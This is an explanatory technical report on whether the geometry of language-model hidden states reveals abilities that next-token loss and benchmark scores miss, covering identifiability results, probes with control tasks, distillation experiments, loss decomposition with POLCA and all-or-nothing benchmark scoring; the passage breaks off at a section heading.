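# Do Loss and Benchmark Scores Miss Capabilities That the Geometry of a Language Model's Representations Would Reveal?

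## The claim and the measurements it compares

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers train these models on very large collections of text and judge them mostly by their loss, which measures how well they predict text, and their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. To compute the probabilities, a model first turns the text into long lists of numbers, called its internal representations. Some researchers argue that the geometry of these representations, meaning how the lists are arranged in space, contains information about a model's abilities that loss and benchmark scores miss. If they are right, anyone comparing two models, or one model at two points in its training, should examine the representations as well as the loss and benchmark scores.

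### Next-token loss and benchmark scores

At each position in a text, a language model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Next-token loss is the average over all positions.

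The average loss doesn't show which tokens a model predicts well. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first of two tokens and 0.25 to the second, while another model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 1.04 nats, even though each is better at predicting a different token. Rare skills also have little effect on the average. If an ability affects one token in ten thousand, and learning it raises the probability of those tokens from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on each of them falls by 4.5 nats, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00045 nats.

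A benchmark score is usually the share of problems that the model answers correctly. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), for instance, generates each answer by taking the model's most probable token at every step, then reports the proportion of problems answered correctly. Such a score isolates one ability, which the loss cannot do, but it records only whether each answer is correct. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51 gets zero for that problem, the same as a model that gives the right answer almost no probability. Finer output measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, can show this difference without examining the inside of the model, so geometry has to improve on those measures too.

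### From a hidden state to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token position, called a hidden state or representation. The numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured eight trained models with 28 to 48 layers and representations of 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

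*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the text "The keys to the cabinet" to show how a prediction comes out of such a point. The next word should be "are", since the subject is "keys". After the last layer, the model has a hidden state at the position of "cabinet". The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the hidden state. The model multiplies the hidden state by the row for "are", number by number, and adds up the products to get a score, the logit of "are". It computes every other token's logit in the same way. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If "are" and "is" were the only tokens, and the logit of "are" were higher by 1, "are" would get a probability of 0.73, and the loss on that token would be 0.31 nats.

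The model learns its unembedding during training. He and colleagues took a hidden state from Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). They used the checkpoint from step 1,000 of 143,000. The unembedding from that step gave "is" a higher logit than "are", but the unembedding from the end of training gave "are" the higher logit for the same hidden state. The hidden state already contained the information about the plural subject, in a form that the early model's output did not express.

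### What geometric and topological measures describe

Running a model on a few thousand texts and keeping one hidden state from each produces a cloud of points. Geometric measures describe the cloud's shape. Spread is whether the points vary about equally in many directions, like a ball, or mostly along a few, like a cigar. Dimension is the number of directions or coordinates needed to describe the cloud. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, for example, but two coordinates are enough to locate any spot on it. Distance is how far apart points, or groups of points, are. Song and colleagues combine two of these measures: how far the average hidden state of one document is from those of the others, and how many directions the hidden states within a document vary along. In the deeper layers of their trained models, the hidden states within a document typically varied along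 about 117 of the thousands of directions available.

Topological measures describe how many separate clusters the cloud has and whether its points form a loop or surround a hollow, regardless of the exact distances between them. If the hidden states for the twelve months lay in a ring, a topological measure would detect one loop, however squashed the ring was.

The shape of the cloud does not show which differences between points matter for the output. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final hidden state of ten open models along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the prediction and the loss several times as much. This happens because these directions carry a large share of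 the difference between the leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Two hidden states can therefore be close together and still lead to different words.

Papers also differ in which geometry they measure. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies the unembedding matrix, while other papers study hidden states or the surface that the loss forms around a model's weights. In the 2026 paper's models, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, roughly the number of dimensions in use, showed little correlation with the effective rank of the final hidden states, so a finding about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

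### Probes and control tasks

Researchers cannot determine what the hidden states contain from their shape alone, so they train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If its predictions are accurate on new examples, the property is decodable.

A probe's accuracy can reflect what the probe itself learns as well as what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the control task to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags carry no grammatical information, so a probe can only predict them by memorising words. On hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy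 on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A larger probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score has no fixed meaning without two more reference points: a floor, meaning what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, meaning the most that the full input could predict.

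### Four versions of the claim

"Geometry reveals what loss and benchmarks miss" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The difference claim, the most modest one, is that models with equal loss can differ internally. One pair of models is enough to establish it, provided the comparison ignores differences that don't affect predictions. For example, rotating all hidden states and the unembedding together leaves every prediction unchanged. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that even models with almost identical output probabilities can have very dissimilar representations. Their proof does not establish whether such models differ in what they can do.

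The precedence claim is that internal change comes before visible change. Testing it means dating both changes, which requires a series of checkpoints and a rule, fixed beforehand, for when each change counts as having happened. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 properties of words and sentences through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They measured how much the loss's sensitivity to the hidden states is concentrated in the directions that encode each property. This measure first peaked before probe selectivity rose most steeply for 11 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger.

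Whether a geometric signal appears before a capability becomes visible depends on which measurement the researcher uses to mark that moment. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on tasks such as addition and sorting, and found that the log-probability of the correct answer passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. A geometric signal could easily appear after the log-probability passes its halfway mark but before accuracy passes 50%.

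The prediction claim is that a geometric measure predicts performance in a way that loss does not. To test it, researchers need to train many models under different settings and check whether adding the geometric measure to a forecast based on loss improves the forecast. Showing that the measure correlates with performance is not enough, because loss does too. A correlation within a single training run is even weaker evidence, because almost everything changes over the course of training.

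The last claim, the hidden-ability claim, is that representations hold an ability that the outputs do not show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any of the scores they computed from the models' token probabilities. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

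A finding that hidden states reveal more than outputs is only as strong as the output measures it uses for comparison. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write out their answers, ten simple features of the visible text match or beat probes on hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), hidden states added little to a combined set of output measures on one task but rather more on multiple-choice questions.

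### Information and capability

Even a clean result of this kind would concern information, and a capability requires more than information. A capability is a task that a model can be brought to perform by prompting, sampling or light fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Greenblatt and colleagues usefully distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across representative inputs, and it possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt does not supply the ability itself, so it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary. Their definition excludes abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, so this report uses a slightly wider one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also sensibly requires that the performance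 survive small changes of wording.

Decodable information can fall short of a capability because it may be present only because the input is. Hewitt and Liang note that if hidden states preserve the input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In this sense, a perfect record of a chess position "contains" the best move. A linear probe's results are more informative, but the probe still learns from correct labels that the model may never have had.

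A model can also contain information that its answers don't use. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which the correct label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model always gives label 0 a logit of 0, and it gives label 1 a logit of −2 when the correct label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always answers 0 and is right half the time, even though the correct label can always be read from label 1's logit. Something similar happens in real models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials on which a model had picked the wrong candidate. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right candidate 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

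In the tiny example, adding 1.5 to the second logit would correct every answer, so the model is one small adjustment away from the capability. In a real model, nobody knows how much adjustment is needed until someone tries to elicit the capability.

### Why researchers disagree

People who hold the claim point out that loss falls smoothly while particular abilities arrive at different times. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that "loss curves during training offer an incomplete account". They found that the spread of hidden states passes through three phases while the loss simply declines. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which the internal circuit forms before test accuracy jumps. Measures of spread are also convenient because they need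 no answer key and can be quick to compute. The effective rank took about a second per checkpoint for Billa's smallest model.

The doubters reply that geometry depends on many things besides ability. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models under varied settings and concluded that geometry "primarily reflects training choices rather than performance". Batch size (how much text the model processes per update) and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) strongly shifted the effective rank of the unembedding but had no consistent effect on performance. This result counts against the prediction claim, at least for models of up to 75 million parameters. The same experiment supports the difference claim, since it produced many models with nearly equal loss and very different effective rank.

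## What equal loss guarantees about representations

Equal loss does not guarantee that two models make the same predictions, so it guarantees even less about their internal representations. How much those representations can differ depends on how closely the models' output probabilities agree, which loss measures only roughly.

### From equal loss to equal outputs

A model's loss is the entropy of the text, which is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong distribution. If the entropy is 1.5 nats and two models both have a loss of 1.8, each has a KL divergence of 0.3 nats from the true probabilities. But the models may be wrong about different tokens, and the divergence between them can be larger than 0.3. Two models with equal loss are guaranteed to give the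 same probabilities only when that loss is the lowest possible, which is the entropy, because both then give the true probabilities.

A small KL divergence between two models guarantees similar behaviour. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if two sources of text are close enough in KL divergence, no yes-or-no test that looks at a text and the next k tokens can tell them apart by more than a small margin. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which for a single next token limits the difference in probability to the square root of half the divergence. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the two models' probabilities for any token or set of tokens differ by at most 0.07 on average. Whether their hidden states also agree depends on whether the outputs match exactly or only nearly.

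### Identical outputs fix the last layer up to a linear map

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two language models, or similar networks, have the same number of dimensions and give every token the same probability in every context, then a single invertible matrix A converts one model's final hidden states into the other's. If f(x) and f′(x) are the two models' final hidden states for a context x, then f′(x) = A f(x) for every context. Because A is invertible, another matrix can undo the change, so no information is lost.

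The proof starts by dividing the probability of "are" by the probability of "is". The softmax denominator cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio is the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows. The two models have equal probabilities, so this number is the same in both. Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If the hidden state has m dimensions, m suitable pairs give enough equations to solve for one model's hidden state in terms of the other's. The solution uses only the unembedding rows, which don't depend on the context, so the same matrix maps one model's hidden state to the other's in every context.

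The pairs are suitable if their difference vectors point in m independent directions. This is the main part of the diversity condition, which in later versions of the theorem also requires the hidden states to vary in every direction. Having m independent directions requires at least m + 1 tokens, a requirement language models usually meet easily. The smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

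In *All or None* (2024), Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues give an example of two models that have identical output probabilities but whose hidden states are not related by any linear map. Both models use three tokens with the unembedding rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). All three rows begin with 1, so the first coordinate of the hidden state adds the same amount to every logit and has no effect on the probabilities. The second model can therefore apply a nonlinear function to that coordinate without changing its outputs.

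Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation to measure how close real models come to being linearly related. It finds the linear combinations of one model's coordinates that correlate best with linear combinations of the other's. The mean correlation is 1 if a linear map relates the two models' representations exactly and 0 if they have no linear relation. The researchers ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2, reduced each representation to its main directions and compared every pair of models. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it, because the theorem assumes identical outputs and models of different sizes don't have them.

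The theorem covers only the last layer. Researchers have no corresponding result for earlier layers, where most of the computation happens and many geometric studies take their measurements.

### Nearly identical outputs do not

Two separately trained models practically never produce exactly the same outputs, and the guarantee does not hold even in a weaker form when their outputs nearly match. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with almost identical outputs can have very dissimilar representations. Five tokens and two dimensions are enough to illustrate their construction.

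In a toy model, the unembedding rows of tokens A, B, C, D and E lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, in that order, each at a distance of 3 from the centre. Every hidden state has length 1 and points towards the row of the token that the model predicts. A second model has the same rows in the order A, D, B, E, C, and each hidden state moves with the row of its predicted token. Both models predict the same token in every context, with a probability of 0.79. When that token is A, the first model gives B and E a probability of 0.10 each and C and D 0.003 each, while the second gives C and D 0.10 each and B and E 0.003 each. The KL divergence between these two distributions is 0.65 nats.

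Lengthening all the unembedding rows from 3 to 18, without changing the hidden states, makes both models almost certain of their predictions. The tokens they disagree about then have probabilities below 0.000004. KL divergence weights each disagreement by the token's probability, so it falls to 0.00016 nats. The two models' hidden states are still in different orders, and the canonical correlation between them is exactly zero.

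Nielsen and colleagues proved that this works for any divergence above zero and any number of dimensions smaller than the number of tokens. In their simulation, lengthening the rows from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

The next token is less certain in real text than in this example, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways. But the construction mainly depends on most tokens having negligible probability, and often only a few next tokens are plausible. How a model arranges the thousands of implausible tokens has almost no effect on its loss.

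The construction also shows why a difference in representation does not by itself imply a difference in ability. The two pentagon models have the same accuracy on any test that scores only their top answer, and differ only in how they rank the wrong answers.

To check trained networks, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This is good evidence that models with equal loss can arrange their representations differently. It is not an example of the theorem, though, because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1 nats, nearly as large as the loss. Two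 dimensions are also very few for ten classes, and larger networks may differ less in their representations. When they trained networks with layers 16 to 256 units wide on artificial data with two-dimensional inputs, the wider networks learned more similar representations.

### Logit distance gives a guarantee that KL divergence does not

When the pentagon models' rows have length 18, their logits for each of the four wrong tokens differ by about 20, even though the KL divergence between the models is only 0.00016 nats. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare models by logit distance. They first shift each model's logits to sum to zero, which leaves the output probabilities unchanged. They then square the difference between the two models' logits for each token, sum the squares over the vocabulary, and average the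 sums over contexts. The logit distance is the square root of that average.

A small logit distance does imply similar representations. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' final hidden states is at least 1 − d²/(mμ), where d is the logit distance, m is the number of dimensions, and μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the m directions it uses. The logit distance must therefore be small relative to the variation in the weakest direction, so the guarantee is weak for a model that hardly uses some of its dimensions. A related theorem shows that if a linear probe can read a concept from one model's final hidden states, some linear probe on the other model can reproduce its answers with an error that shrinks in proportion to the squared logit distance.

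Two models can give different answers even when their representations have high canonical correlation. Rotating one model's hidden states by 45 degrees one way and its unembedding rows by 45 degrees the other way leaves both sets of vectors perfectly correlated with the originals, but changes the model's answers.

KL divergence can limit the logit distance only if no token has too small a probability. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, and τ is below 1/3, then:

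squared logit distance ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

Suppose that τ is 0.00001 and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats. The bound multiplies the KL divergence by 4(ln τ)²/τ, which is about 53 million, so the squared logit distance can be as large as 530,000. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would allow a typical logit to differ by 3.3, which changes the odds of a token by a factor of 26. The bound therefore barely constrains the logits. To bring it down to 1, the KL divergence would have to be below 0.00000002 nats.

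A better proof would not help much, because the dependence on 1/τ is unavoidable. Suppose there are only two tokens, and one model gives the rare token a probability of 0.00002 while the other gives it 0.00001. The token's log-probabilities differ by 0.69, which would be a substantial disagreement about a common token, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.000004 nats. Reducing both probabilities by the same factor shrinks the divergence further and leaves the difference at 0.69.

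### What a student model keeps

The choice between KL divergence and logits arises in practice in distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The usual method minimises the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with two ways of matching the logits, using either squared or absolute differences.

Their most telling experiment used SUB, a set of artificial bird images. The teacher learned to recognise 33 species and also 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The students learned from the teacher's outputs. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to read the attributes from the final representations, with these average results on test images:

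| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student matching KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits (squared) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of 0.03. The student trained with KL divergence recognised the species slightly better than its teacher but had lost nearly all the linearly readable information about attributes. Testing species recognition alone would not have revealed this. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where the canonical correlation was 0.52 for the KL student and about 0.77 for the others, with accuracies between 0.48 and 0.49.

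In the bird experiment, as on a small synthetic dataset, the students that matched logits ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimise it. Part of their advantage may therefore come from easier training, and the bird experiment does not show that representations can differ when KL divergence is equal. It does show that a student can match a teacher's accuracy without copying what a linear probe can read from the teacher. None of these experiments used language models, and the researchers warn that a teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be noise that a student would do better to ignore.

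### Equal loss and unequal transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, asked whether models with equal loss differ in how useful they are for other tasks, as well as in their representations. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on ordinary text, so they generated their own datasets. One came from a random grammar, one from a hidden Markov model (a simple process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each), and one from OPT, an existing language model, with its vocabulary cut to 2,000 tokens. For each source they could calculate the true probabilities and hence the minimum loss. They trained models to fill in masked tokens, rather than predict the next token, until the loss was close to the minimum.

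The downstream tasks, meaning the tasks they used to test the trained models, included identifying a hidden grammatical symbol or a hidden state behind a sentence. In most of the comparisons they trained a linear classifier on the model's representations. They found three ways to get nearly equal loss with unequal accuracy:

- **Longer training.** Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.
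- **Larger models.** At the same loss, increasing the model's size raised accuracy by 6.9% on the grammar data, 4.5% on the hidden Markov data and 2.0% on the OPT data.
- **A different training method.** The researchers added an objective designed to damage downstream performance without raising the loss. On one grammar task, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.1%, while the loss went only from 3.204 to 3.206.

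They also tested an imaginary look-up-table model. It represents a masked sentence as the list of correct probabilities for the missing token, so its loss is the minimum, 3.196. A linear classifier on these lists reached only 71.2% on the same task, well below both trained models. Perfect predictions are evidently not enough to make the grammar easy for a linear classifier to read. The trained models' representations contained information about the sentence in a more accessible form than the probabilities alone.

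These results do not contradict the identifiability theorem, which applies only when both models have reached the minimum loss. Their outputs are then identical, and their last layers should contain the same linearly readable information. The trained models here had losses 0.008 and 0.010 nats above the minimum, which is about the divergence in the worked example above, where the guarantee is already useless. The theorem also requires both models to have the same number of dimensions, and models of different sizes do not. Finally, the classifiers read the representations at every position, whereas the training loss constrains only the prediction at the masked position.

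Flatness did track accuracy. A model is in a flat region of the loss if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss. Liu and colleagues measured this with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up how sharply the loss curves along each weight, so a lower trace means a flatter region. On another grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the deliberately damaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among models of increasing size with almost the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

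Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation. Even a perfect language model cannot predict the next token with certainty, so each batch of training text keeps changing the weights after the loss has reached its minimum. They proved that, for simple stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, these changes gradually move the weights towards flatter solutions. In a toy language of matching brackets, they proved that the flattest solution counts opening and closing brackets, which also solves the downstream task. Less flat solutions can predict the missing bracket using random features that don't help on other tasks.

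Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that loss misses something about ability. The evidence is limited because the data were simplified and the researchers lacked the resources to train models on real text to the minimum loss. Flatness also describes the loss landscape, not the shape of the hidden states. The experiment gives a reason to look inside models with equal loss, but it doesn't show that measuring the spread or dimension of their hidden states would have identified the better ones.

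### Measures that change while the outputs stay the same

The converse of the identifiability theorem also holds. If an invertible linear map changes the final hidden states and the unembedding changes to compensate, the outputs stay exactly the same. A geometric measure that changes under such a map can therefore differ between two models with identical outputs.

Suppose three of a model's hidden states are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the first is the second, at a distance of 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10 and divide the first number in every unembedding row by 10, their products stay the same, and so do all the logits, probabilities, losses and benchmark scores. But the second state is now at a distance of 10 from the first, so the first state's nearest neighbour is now the third, at a distance of 2.

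Stretching the representations changes distances and angles, along with measures built on them, such as effective rank. It also changes the results of persistent homology, a topological method that records the distances at which a loop appears and disappears. Rescaling the weights changes flatness because it alters how sharply the loss curves along each weight. Stretching does not change canonical correlation or the number of directions along which the points vary at all. A linear probe's accuracy also stays the same, since refitting its weights compensates for the stretching, although a probe with a penalty on large weights may give a slightly different result.

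Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes this argument for hidden layers in general, where later computation can undo the map. He proposes measuring geometry in the outputs instead. For each pair of contexts, he calculates the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard distance between probability distributions, between a model's two next-token distributions. He then checks whether two models rank the pairs by distance in the same order. Across ten models with different architectures and between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.88. Using distances between hidden states instead gave 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last. When he applied random linear maps that left the models' behaviour unchanged, agreement between hidden states fell, while agreement between outputs did not change.

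Some of the apparent difference between models' representations is thus a difference in coordinates. The figure of about 0.6 is still well above zero, so training leads different models to partly similar coordinates even though they could produce the same outputs with different ones. Picozzi's result also means that geometry can sometimes be measured from outputs. His distances can be calculated without access to hidden states, and they contain far more detail than the average loss.

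A measure that depends on the choice of coordinates can still be useful, but it could reveal less. Two models with identical outputs in every context respond identically to every prompt, so prompting and sampling couldn't bring out an ability in one and not the other, though fine-tuning could. In the stretched example, plain gradient descent on the unembedding would change the logits 100 times as fast along the first coordinate, because the hidden state is ten times as large there and enters the calculation twice. Kornblith and colleagues, whose argument Nielsen and colleagues discuss, object for related reasons to similarity measures that ignore all linear maps. They prefer measures that ignore only rotations and reflections, which don't change the course of gradient descent. A measure of stretch might therefore help predict how readily a model learns a new task, and the fine-tuning results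 for Kulkarni and colleagues' 108 models can test this.

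## Finer output measures to try before geometry

Researchers can recover much of what an average loss or benchmark score misses by measuring the loss on particular groups of tokens, looking at the probability of correct answers, or testing the model in a different way. None of these measures requires looking inside the model. Researchers learn something new about ability from geometry only if it adds to what these measures show.

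### Splitting the average loss

Suppose a skill matters for one token in 1,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.004 nats. But in a test text of a million tokens, 1,000 depend on the skill, and the average loss on those alone falls by the full 4 nats.

This only works if someone knows which tokens to pick out. Some skills have obvious tokens, such as closing brackets or verbs that must agree with a distant subject. When nobody knows what to look for, researchers can record every token's loss at each checkpoint and group the tokens whose losses fall at the same times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this and found that it misses some skills. One token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times, and many sudden improvements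 at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore also splits each token's loss.

### How POLCA works

Training moves a model's weights through a space with one dimension for each weight. POLCA estimates how much of the change in a token's loss came from movement in each of a few dozen directions in that space.

1. **Choose the directions.** At regular intervals in training, the researchers find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out whatever the earlier directions already cover. They drop any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, because the weights were probably just swinging back and forth there.
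2. **Divide up each change in loss.** For every token, direction and pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they calculate

   change in loss ≈ slope × step + ½ × curvature × step²

The step is how far the weights moved in a given direction, and the slope and curvature describe how a token's loss varies along it. Calculating the curvature for every token would take too long, so the method estimates it from the curvature of the average loss. Adding up the changes over time gives each token a separate loss curve for each direction. For one direction at a time, the method removes the tokens whose loss rose along it. A clustering algorithm then groups the remaining tokens by the shape of their curves and sets aside those that fit no group. Finally, the method finds the training step at which each curve accelerates most. If this typically happens after the ordinary loss has flattened out, the group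 has a hidden breakthrough.

To see why the second step helps, suppose the weights move by 0.1 in each of two directions, and a token's loss has a curvature of 20 in both. In the first direction the slope is −6, so the loss changes by −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5 nats. In the second the slope is +3, so the loss changes by +0.3 + 0.1 = +0.4 nats. Together the two movements lower the token's loss by only 0.1 nats, a fifth of the drop from the first movement alone.

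### What POLCA found in arithmetic and English

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Each answer has four digits, so 1,250 test sums gave them 5,000 tokens to track. The model had to learn to add the digits in each place and to carry a 1 from the next lower place.

Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly recovered the four digit places but not carrying. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one. This is about chance level, since 45% to 50% of the digits in the tens and hundreds places of random sums involve a carry. POLCA's best group was 97% carries and contained 74% of all the carries it clustered. Knowing about carrying in advance would not have helped much, because the ordinary loss curves for digits with and without a carry were hard to tell apart.

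This comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because a good group could turn up in any of up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss curves gave only one set of groups. The researchers also chose the clustering settings that worked best on arithmetic. But the extra chances don't fully explain POLCA's result, since an older method that assigns loss changes to individual weights also had 50 chances, and its best group reached 79%.

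The evidence for hidden breakthroughs is weaker. About 36% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. When the researchers replaced their chosen directions with random ones, carries still made up 90% of the best group, but only 3% of groups had a hidden breakthrough. The number of hidden breakthroughs therefore depends heavily on the choice of directions. The definition also sets no minimum size, and every curve accelerates most at some point, so a small late wobble could count.

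For English, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. After they dropped four directions, 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss moved one way for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and the opposite way for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The ordinary loss curves showed only one simple skill, completing nouns that span several tokens. These results are harder to check than the arithmetic ones because there are no known correct skill labels for English. The researchers refined the descriptions by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each group.

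POLCA needs the model's weights and frequent checkpoints, so it is not purely an output measure. Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models, and they expect the computation needed to find the directions to be an obstacle for larger ones. POLCA also addresses a narrower question than whether outputs hide an ability. It shows when training improved carrying and which change in the weights was responsible, but testing the finished model on sums is enough to tell whether it can carry.

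### Why steady progress can look sudden

Benchmarks that require a completely correct answer hide progress in a different way. If an answer has ten tokens and the model's errors on them are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the accuracy on one token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
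| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The rise in per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 is twice as large as the rise from 0.8 to 0.9, but on a benchmark of 100 problems it would add about three correct answers, while the later rise would add 24. Someone who saw only the benchmark score might conclude that the model suddenly acquired the skill near the end. Per-token accuracy would have shown the improvement much earlier.

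This effect was central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which are abilities that seem to appear only in models above a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the sudden appearance comes from all-or-nothing scoring, and proposed continuous scores such as token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to correct an answer. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Du and colleagues showed in 2024 that the pattern also depends on the task. Models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters did no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, or on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Yet models of the same sizes improved smoothly on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

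The arithmetic in the table could explain the result on GSM8K, where a model must get a chain of steps right. It doesn't explain the result on MMLU, where the model makes a single choice per question, although picking the top option is also a kind of threshold.

Koh and colleagues' own results support part of Schaeffer's argument. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, throughout its training. Its accuracy was noisy and tended to fall with more training, while its loss on the correct answers, a continuous score, improved smoothly. But on benchmarks whose answers look unlike ordinary training text, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy.

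A jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that anything changed suddenly inside a model, and accuracy stuck at chance is weak evidence that the model is learning nothing. Some abilities may still arrive suddenly on every sensible measure. Grokking, in which a small network starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, is a possible example. Either way, the jumps are a practical problem. Koh and colleagues accept that accuracy on reasoning tasks often becomes reliable only above 7 billion parameters, and looked for a score that is informative in much smaller models.

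### Predicting reasoning from a better loss

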